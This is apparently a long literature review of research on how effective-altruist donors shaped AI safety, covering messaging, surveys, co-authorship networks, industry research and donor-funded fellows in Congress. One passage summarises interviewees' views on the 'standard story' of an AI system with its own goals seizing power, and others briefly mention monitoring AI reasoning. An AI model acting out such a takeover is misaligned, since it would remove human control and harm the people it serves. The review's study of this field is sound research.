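Gleiberman's best evidence that leaders hid their priorities comes from conversations about publicity. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, discussed the project that became 80,000 Hours with a high-school student. When the student noted that the project only talked about lives saved, the leader answered that this was exactly right for its "public face", and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on AI, wrote that sending money to Africa was the only thing that would strike the public as obviously good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

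These effective altruists clearly thought about what to leave out, but they said so on public forums. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals and often became concerned about existential risk later. 80,000 Hours had a web page about Bostrom's institute that same year, and since 2016 it has consistently ranked AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of the world's problems. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty drew many people into the movement, discussed AI risk in the last chapter of his 2015 book for general readers. Gleiberman thinks Singer mistook his younger colleagues' interest in the subject for a thought experiment. If so, a person could have the information and still not realize how seriously others took AI risk.

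Members also disagreed about the tactic. The blogger Ozy Brennan told effective altruists in 2017 to name whichever cause they thought best rather than choose one tactically. A 2019 guide for organisers advised them to mention several causes so that nobody would feel tricked, which suggests that some newcomers had already felt that way. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, accepted the arguments for working on AI but was uneasy that they were so far from the movement's public material. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. Another member, who joined because of the poverty charities and took several years to accept longtermism, wrote that he "never felt duped". Forum posts are a poor guide to which reaction was more common, because people who felt deceived and left had little reason to keep posting.

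The paper's weakest step is its inference from such posts that the two versions "result from a deliberate strategy". Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and to posts about communication and recruitment. This was a good way to learn how influential people thought about publicity, but it was bound to find calculation about how to present ideas, as a search through any charity's marketing discussions would. She doesn't count how many leaders favoured keeping quiet, or what share of introductory pages mentioned AI each year, though her archived web pages would allow the second count.

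Gleiberman also relies on the "funnel model" that the Centre for Effective Altruism published in 2018, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. The Centre's labels describe how involved people are. The link between involvement and causes comes from a 2017 survey of members, whose organisers noted that poverty appealed most to newcomers and AI became more appealing with time. Gleiberman takes this as evidence of conversion, and some members did describe their own conversions. But the same pattern would appear if people who cared only about poverty tended to leave, and she mentions that many who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018.

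Gleiberman later wrote a dissertation on the same distinction. In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes its description of global poverty as "merely a stepping stone" towards the aims of transhumanism, the movement to transform the human condition through technology. Weiss-Blatt accuses effective altruism's founders of planning "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits. Most of her evidence is forum posts that also appear in the 2023 paper. She leaves out the member who never felt duped and Gleiberman's statement that she has no doubt everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Sincerity doesn't rule out misleading the public, though, since people who fear extinction have a strong motive to choose their words for effect.

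The posts show that several influential members recommended playing down AI and that much of the introductory material began with poverty. They do not show that members planned this together. The most awkward remark for the movement came in 2018 from Jonas Vollmer, who said that his fundraising organisation, Raising for Effective Giving, prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. Even he did not say that money given for poverty went to other causes.

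### Three causes compared

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), an article in *Economy and Society*, describes disagreements among effective altruists about whose welfare matters most and how much risk a donor should take. Taillandier and colleagues attribute the movement's growing attention to AI to these disagreements. The article's funding figures suggest that fighting poverty was more than a way to recruit people. In 2018, GiveWell claimed to have directed more than $140 million to highly effective charities, while Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $170 million for AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice and animal welfare combined.

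The article combines three projects that began separately. Samantha Vanderslott had used 55 interviews to study how scientists and campaigners made "neglected tropical diseases" into a policy category. Neil Stephens had studied cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, through 76 interviews and direct observation. Apolline Taillandier had traced the political history of transhumanism through archives and 46 interviews in California and England. For the joint article they did 40 more interviews, for a total of 217, and read charity evaluations, policy documents and grantmakers' explanations.

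Effective altruists used similar tools for all three causes. They ranked problems by the same three criteria as 80,000 Hours and estimated how much good an extra dollar would do. Taillandier and colleagues call this "philanthropic metric work" and find that it settled fewer questions than one might expect. In 2012 Giving What We Can had to revise its estimate of the value of deworming pills because of serious errors in the underlying figures. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates charities for donors, thought cultured meat might take anywhere from 10 to 70 years to compete on price. It called its own calculation for one leading charity too speculative, but still recommended the field to donors. Effective altruists had even less to base calculations on for AI. When a method leaves this much room for judgement, the people who decide on the grants have more influence than one would expect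 from a process based on numbers.

Effective altruists' influence on the science itself differed much more. With tropical diseases, they mostly paid to distribute existing treatments. Alan Fenwick, the parasitologist who founded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, was surprised by the income their recommendations brought him, but they rarely worked with him on anything new. In cultured meat, they founded companies, worked for them and funded related nonprofits. One interviewee guessed that they made up 20 to 40 per cent of the people in the field. In AI safety, they tried to create the academic expertise itself. The comparison suggests that donors have most control over a field's direction when it has few established experts, as happened in the early years of bioethics. An equally plausible explanation is that the problems required different work, since doctors already had pills for worms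 but nobody had a method for controlling advanced AI.

In the interviews, people explain choices they made against their own interests or declined to make, which they rarely do in forum posts. A computer science professor said that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. A philanthropist could fill that gap, and his comment implies that other funders were steering researchers too. A graduate student at first found the arguments about AI safety hard to reconcile with what he knew of machine learning. Thinking about the moral value of future people changed his mind. For him, at least, the philosophy mattered as well as the career opportunities.

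Taillandier and colleagues also recount an episode that does not fit well with the idea that the movement followed a plan set at its founding. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder and later head of Open Philanthropy, explained why he wouldn't recommend a grant to MIRI. He accepted that an unfriendly superintelligent AI would be an existential risk, but doubted that the institute could do anything about it, and noted that few people who should be better placed to judge the institute endorsed it. He changed his position in 2015. So one of the most important people in the movement took AI risk seriously early on, as Gleiberman would expect, but was unwilling to fund work on it for several years.

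The article has better evidence of effective altruists' ambitions than of their results. They told the interviewers that they wanted to remake parts of academia, and some outsiders complained about their confidence, but nobody measured what scientists in these fields would have studied without effective altruism. Most of the interviews come from separate projects, with different questions and dates between 2010 and 2023. Vanderslott's first 55 interviews were with scientists, officials and aid workers who had no particular reason to discuss effective altruism. Differences between the three causes may therefore partly reflect whom each researcher interviewed.

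### Technical problems and social ones

In their handbook chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff look more directly at what the donors paid for. They find that privately funded efforts to reduce extreme AI risks have concentrated more on technical problems than social ones. The pioneers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute thought mainly about how to make a superintelligent system share human values, which they treated as a very hard research problem. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare, by contrast, presented their causes early on as problems of how society behaves.

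This affects who can take part, since few people can contribute to mathematical work on how an AI agent makes decisions, while anyone can eat less meat or join a march. Campos and Schiff point to Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who won real changes with very little money. He used advertisements and demonstrations to threaten the reputations of companies such as Revlon while talking regularly to their employees. When Campos and Schiff wrote, AI safety had only a tiny protest movement, made up mostly of experts. People in AI safety also had close friends at the AI companies, which might discourage donors in the field from funding anything too hostile to those companies.

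The chapter is a narrative review of academic papers, journalism, blog posts and grant pages. It does not define a body of texts or a rule for choosing sources, and it gives no count to support its central finding. Sorting Open Philanthropy's grants into technical and social work, year by year, would show how lopsided the spending was and whether the balance has changed. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants after the release of ChatGPT.

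Campos and Schiff's history gives reason to doubt that donors caused the field's technical emphasis, because MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, a decade before the large grants. They make a better case that donors changed the kind of technical research being done around 2015, when new funders and researchers arrived who were less pessimistic than MIRI, expected AI to improve gradually, and wanted to run experiments on real systems in cooperation with companies. The newcomers included Karnofsky, as well as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who would each lead OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start their own organisations. Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, and Campos and Schiff think this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. The timing fits their account, but machine learning was also advancing fast in those years,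 and researchers might have turned to experiments on the newly capable systems whoever was paying.

The chapter's most useful example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which people in the movement still argue about. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened the dangers that the donor feared. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised money from others or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have won Open Philanthropy a say in how the company approached safety. These two defences are in some tension, because money that was easy to replace should not have bought much of a say. Both could be true if OpenAI valued the relationship more than the cash. Published documents are unlikely to settle the argument, because it depends on what OpenAI's founders would have done if Open Philanthropy had turned them down.

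### The argument from ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres look much further back for the origins of these ideas. Their article appeared in April 2024 in the same issue of First Monday as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. It groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share a hope that technology will transform humanity or carry intelligence into space. Rationalism is an online movement for clearer reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

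Gebru and Torres try to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, the question posed on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about their article. They argue that much of the motivation goes back to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century campaign to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They also argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. The article is a history of ideas based on the writings and affiliations of prominent people, so it has no sample from which to estimate how common a belief is.

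A line of descent does run from eugenics through transhumanism to AI safety and effective altruism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gleiberman also traces AI safety to transhumanist circles, as do Campos and Schiff, and a researcher at Bostrom's institute told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism was, in a broad sense, the continuation of transhumanism. Critics and insiders largely agree on this history.

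An idea can outlive the purposes of the people who first had it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed much of the statistics of correlation and regression, and researchers now use those methods to detect racial bias in hiring software. Gebru and Torres would answer that they are talking about attitudes that survive today, and a history can help researchers decide where to look for them. But showing that such attitudes are widespread would require evidence about the people now doing the work. Globaia, which has turned Gebru and Torres's article into a set of short definitions, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know of any connection.

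People's intellectual origins also explain too little about what they want now. MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up AGI, began working on its dangers in 2005, and has since called for governments to halt its development. MIRI's founder and intellectual roots stayed the same throughout. Companies also have an obvious reason to want a machine that can do most human work, regardless of what their founders have read.

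The article also makes an argument that is independent of the genealogy it traces. Jaiswal (2025) puts this argument first in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for. A system meant to do anything has no defined use to test it against, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for specific tasks, with their own safety procedures. Many AI safety researchers share the worry about testing, although they are among the article's targets.

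### From manifestos to laws

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the two sides of this quarrel with a third group, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They chose one manifesto-style text from a prominent voice in each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy. In each text, they examined the future its writers hoped for or feared, their picture of society, the role they gave to science, and how much control they thought people had.

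In *The Problem*, superintelligent AI wipes out humanity unless governments cooperate to stop it. Andreessen expects markets and technology to solve every material problem if regulators keep out of the way. DAIR wants affected communities to shape research and to be free to refuse harmful systems altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev find deterministic language in all three texts and think it makes other policies harder to imagine. In each text, the future follows a fixed course unless people adopt the writers' remedy.

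Three texts are little evidence for conclusions about three movements. MIRI is an especially awkward choice to represent everyone who worries about existential risk because, as Campos and Schiff show, much of the money and research since 2015 has gone to people who are less pessimistic. Manifestos also tend to be more dramatic than their writers' daily work. "Determinism" is a loose description of a warning, since someone who says that a dam will burst unless engineers repair it believes that the outcome depends on the engineers. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves note that DAIR doesn't regard AI as inevitable.

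They then look for the same determinism in government policy and find it nearly everywhere. The American executive order of 2023 used the amount of computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation, which they read as assuming that bigger models are more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into fixed categories of risk. They see other versions in Brazil, Russia and China, where governments treat AI as the route to economic growth or national independence. These last examples weaken any suggestion that the manifestos were responsible. If Russian and Chinese officials arrived at deterministic policies without the influence of MIRI or DAIR, American officials could have done so too. The version of *The Problem* that they analyse is also from 2025, after both the executive order and the AI Act. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years, but the policies would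 then need to be compared with those earlier texts.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this gap, writing that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other way, and they suggest interviews to find out. Reading more manifestos would not help much. Writers control what goes into a document, so it is good evidence of how they wanted readers to see an issue, and private or semi-private discussions like those on Felicifia can also show what they were trying to achieve. But any effect comes later, on other people who may never have read the document or may already have agreed with it, and who seldom write down what persuaded them.

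Karnofsky is a rare exception because he both read these texts and decided on the grants. In 2016 he published an account of how he had come to treat AI as a priority. According to Taillandier and colleagues, he credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, with helping to convince him that no established academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He may have remembered the story as neater than it was, and he had an interest in making the decision look well reasoned. But by his account, the writers changed his mind before the grants had much chance to affect the field.

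## Surveys, interviews and publication maps

Karnofsky published an account of how he changed his mind about AI, but few of the people who now work on its dangers have done the same. So researchers have had to question people in the field, or trace their contacts through records such as the lists of authors on papers, to find out whether donors built a closed, like-minded community.

### How people came to the field

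In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy staff surveyed people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. In 2026, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, published results from the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The survey asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Of the 329 respondents, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding.

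This is the most direct evidence so far that donors' money helped the field grow, but it comes from a funder evaluating its own grants. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people. People who entered the field another way were less likely to receive the survey. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, which may have brought its grantees to mind. For the 2020 survey, staff had invited people whom they and their advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and some of those advisers worked at organisations covered by the survey.

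Even with a perfect sample, a survey of people in the field would leave out everyone who went to a university group and then did something else. Eighty-two respondents named such a group, and that figure would be the same whether the groups had reached 1,000 students or 20,000, though they would look far more effective if they had reached only 1,000. The survey also can't show how many of the 82 would have found the subject without a group.

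The grantmaker asked several people about this directly, but admits to cherry-picking them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Personal grants had also removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped things up by perhaps six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but thinks a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. A list of top influences counts all these cases equally, even though the money may have created an organisation in one case and saved half a year in another.

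Writing also mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky's work came just behind the conferences, at 11 per cent, and he, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom, Ord and Scott Alexander together had 101 mentions. This fits the evidence that the ideas had a following before the large grants. But the effects of reading and recruitment are hard to separate. For example, someone handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received Ord's *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard.

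The results are also old, mainly capturing what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. The grantmaker thinks newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly, without going through effective altruism first. The conferences and student groups might get a smaller share of the credit in a survey of people who joined after ChatGPT.

### How far they agree

Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent one and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. He reports in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that he found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected.

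The standard story is that an AI system with goals of its own seizes power. Seven of the 17 accepted some version of it and two rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, pointed out that language models usually interpret short requests as people intend, whereas the story was based on a machine that took every request disastrously literally. He thought an AI might take over, but only because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance of extreme, irreversible inequality, which worried her more, at about 5 per cent. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions if these came to depend on AI systems that couldn't follow social rules.

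They disagreed about remedies too. Seven stressed regulation, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone.

He also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the interviews are good evidence that dissent existed but poor evidence of how common it was. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out some of the most pessimistic people in the field, who could not answer the many criticisms others made of them. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so he could not have found disagreement on the belief outsiders question most often.

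The interviewees largely agreed with critics who call the community closed. Eight called it too insular, and some of them complained about its jargon, its distance from universities or its dismissal of AI ethics. Four thought that too many people deferred to a few leading thinkers. Richard Ngo worried about the movement's tendency to seek power. As one example, he said that it favoured people concerned about AI risk when it gave out jobs and grants.

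In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, a more senior group than earlier respondents, and 59 agreed to have their responses published. Their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. Asked which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources, they put advocacy and policy near the top and technical safety research tenth. Leaders of a field that donors supposedly pushed towards technical problems now think other work has a greater need for additional resources.

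They did agree on one priority, with 73 per cent wanting more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of ideas, and had recommended essays arguing for this priority before the event. An organiser accepted the point about invitations but doubted that the essays had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. A consensus could form this way in a small community, but the exchange does not establish whether this one did.

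Outside AI safety, existential risk ranks much lower. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of researchers were most worried about it, and it was not among their top ten concerns. McLean cites a survey of 2,704 machine learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A researcher could easily believe that and still worry more about misinformation, so the other 97 per cent did not necessarily think the risk was negligible. AI safety researchers differ from the wider discipline mostly in how they rank the danger, and people who rank it first have an obvious reason to join the field.

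### Who writes papers with whom

Lists of authors show who has worked together without depending, as surveys do, on what people choose to say about themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used them in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to test whether safety and ethics researchers work separately. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on AI and language technology, and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

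They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They combined each author's papers to classify the author in the same way. Then they linked coauthors, leaving out people with only one paper, and measured homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind. It was 83.1 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if these authors had chosen collaborators regardless of group.

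Roytburg and Miller describe this as more than four in five collaborations. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links were to other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links were to other ethics authors. Oddly, the overall figure is higher than both, but the three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author. Of every 1,000 remaining links, 469 would join two safety authors, 362 two ethics authors, and 169 one of each. Mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the people in the network, so the overall figure would describe collaboration only among the other 49 per cent.

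Suppose, for example, that Ana, Ben and Eve write a paper with two safety keywords, "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "jailbreaking". Eve also writes a paper with Carl and Dina that has one ethics keyword, "gender bias". Each of the other four has also written another piece of the same kind alone, so all five belong in the network. Each joint paper creates three links, six in total. Eve's score is two-thirds, so she is mixed, and the result depends on how the researcher treats her.

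| What happens to Eve | Links counted | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her links are left out | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| She joins safety, where most of her keywords are | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| She stays mixed, and her links count as crossing | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Nobody in the example has changed their behaviour. The groups look completely separate only because the rule leaves out Eve, the one person who connects them. The real network probably has fewer people like Eve than the 51 per cent suggests, because a single stray word is enough to classify an author as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which plenty of ethics researchers must have used in an abstract.

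The keywords also poorly match the field the donors fund. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a governance researcher on an Open Philanthropy grant could count as an ethicist. An engineer who stops a company's chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions counts as a safety researcher, whether or not she is concerned with extinction risk. The network covers only conference proceedings, so it misses the forum posts and preprints in which much of the community publishes.

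Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and concluded that contact between the two groups depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

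They also found that 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each group. Safety researchers seem to form a tighter network than ethics researchers, which fits Metcalf's remark that socially minded work on AI lacked the coherence of its rivals. Shared funding could produce a tight network, but so could a few large companies whose employees write papers together.

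### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared papers by subject instead of by author, which can show that people work on the same problems even if they never work together. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 research organisations and a number of individuals. A paper's label therefore depends on where it came from. A study of jailbreaking presented at FAccT would count as ethics here, whereas Roytburg and Miller would probably have called it safety.

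One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy. The first round used a list for the paper's own field, and the second used both fields' lists together. The second round showed that researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Remedies in the ethics papers often included involving the people a system affects in its design, which was almost absent from the safety papers. The safety papers included methods for monitoring an AI system's written reasoning, which the ethics papers didn't use.

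This partly supports the complaint by Ahmed and colleagues that AI safety ignores work outside its boundaries, since involving affected people is well established in a neighboring field. It fits less well with their claim about a narrow set of technical solutions, because the safety papers covered 56 kinds of risk and 70 kinds of remedy. However, the sample includes Google Research and Meta, and the community that Ahmed and colleagues had in mind may be narrower.

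Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of the two sets of papers year by year and found it growing more alike, mainly because the wording of safety papers moved closer to that of ethics papers. They caution that some of this may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more similar. If the change is real, it happened while the main donors to AI safety were spending heavily, which counts somewhat against the view that their money pushes the two fields apart.

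They say they did not account for private funding, and think it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the camps. The 35 organisations in their published data include nonprofits such as MIRI and Redwood Research as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. Sorting the safety papers by who paid the authors' salaries would give a first look at whether donor-funded groups study different risks from companies and governments. It would not show whether funders influenced the research or chose groups already studying those risks.

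### Outside the universities

The tight safety network partly reflects where its members work. Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, interviewed researchers about why so much AI safety work happens outside universities. Until recently, the AI professor David Krueger said, most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Federal agencies have little interest in funding it, and universities can't afford the computing power that the largest models need. Donors, many with ties to effective altruism, have funded the work instead. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

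By this account, donors became important because other funders stayed away, which makes it more likely that donors' money enlarged the field. Their money would have made much less difference to a nonprofit that could have had a government grant instead.

Relations with universities have since improved. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia had no shortage of students. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Safety researchers have chosen some of the distance that remains. In 2023 Krueger wrote that people outside academia gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences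 take about three months, which is a long time in AI. None of these reasons involves a donor, although researchers who had to satisfy a university hiring committee would have found it harder to avoid the usual places.

The article's best case for influence on the direction of research is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers by taking it apart. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics had taken it up because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund and "There is free pizza". But the method also has independent support. It was the most popular answer when McLean asked which research would reduce existential risk the most,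 with six people for it and two against, and Neel Nanda, one of its best-known practitioners, has said he found at Anthropic that the work suited him very well. Hendrycks names the company's leaders and grantmakers together, and separating their influence would require finding out which group backed the method first.

### The companies' share

AI companies could be responsible for much of the narrowness that critics blame on donors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), compared five companies with six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They call these papers "AI governance research", although most are technical work on making models behave well and have little to do with laws or institutions.

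They conclude that a handful of companies dominate this research, but the companies lead in citations, not in the number of papers. The universities produced 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. Across generative AI as a whole, the companies had about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22, after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

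Company research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads or harms customers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for example, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved.

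Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities did hardly better. Six per cent of their safety papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance and persuasion, compared with 4 per cent of the companies' papers. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see how people use their products, so outsiders often lack the data to study real harms. That lack of data would narrow research in the same way whether a donor, a company or a government paid for it.

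The study doesn't compare companies with donors, because it includes no independent nonprofits. Their influence also overlaps. Before Nanda worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he was heading for a career in finance. He credits an effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours with helping to change his mind. When someone like him publishes at a company, a donor may have helped bring the author into the field while the company chose the problem. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader went further and argued that recruitment by people worried about existential risk had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On that view, some of the companies' influence is an indirect effect of the movement, although DeepMind is older than Open Philanthropy's AI programme.

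To isolate the effect of a grant, a researcher would need to know who applied for money and did not get it. The surveys and interviews reached people who were already in the field or close to it, and the maps cover papers but not grant applications. Records of rejected applicants do exist. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so it must turn away many people who are almost as good as those it accepts. Someone with access to its files could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as with the prize competitions. Many of those who narrowly missed would probably have joined another programme with the same funder, so the comparison would understate the overall effect of the funder's money.

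## Reporting on donor-funded advisers in Washington

Reporters have traced donors' money into government more than social scientists have. Much of their coverage goes back to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which Politico published on 13 October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find policy jobs lasting a year or two.

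The fellows arrived while Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Bordelon's sources feared that Congress would focus on the risk of extinction and neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. They also thought licensing would protect the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy.

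### How a nonprofit can pay a government adviser

Bordelon explained the arrangement by citing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from states, universities and some nonprofits. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires that one of the nonprofit's main functions be to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. The agency seeking to borrow someone reviews the nonprofit's documents and certifies it. According to OPM, the government's personnel office, the certification is permanent and other agencies can accept it. An assignment lasts up to two years, with up to two more if the parties agree.

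These placements are formally loans of staff. Under federal guidance archived in 2008, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, agencies should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the scheme to help anyone change careers. Horizon openly hopes its fellows will move into public service permanently, so its agency placements seem at odds with that guidance, if it still applies.

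Bordelon's explanation, which later articles repeated, seems to fit federal agencies better than Congress. The regulations' definition of a federal agency includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but does not mention senators' offices or committees. OPM can add similar bodies to the definition, though. Fellows on Capitol Hill work under each chamber's own ethics rules.

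Senators who take on someone with an outside salary must report who pays it and how much, using the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). This public form covers anyone who works at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks. House members can also accept externally paid fellows, but the House Ethics Committee tells them not to assign duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The House had no equivalent of the Senate's public form when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined the system for *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

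### What Bordelon could document

The placements are the best-documented part of the story, because Horizon and its donor published them. Open Philanthropy's biographies of the 2022 class, Horizon's first, list 15 people: ten at think tanks, three in federal agencies and two in Congress. Five of them worked on biosecurity rather than AI. Three had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risks, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. But one fellow went to a project on equity in civic technology, and another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that Bordelon describes as building a rival network to draw attention to present harms.

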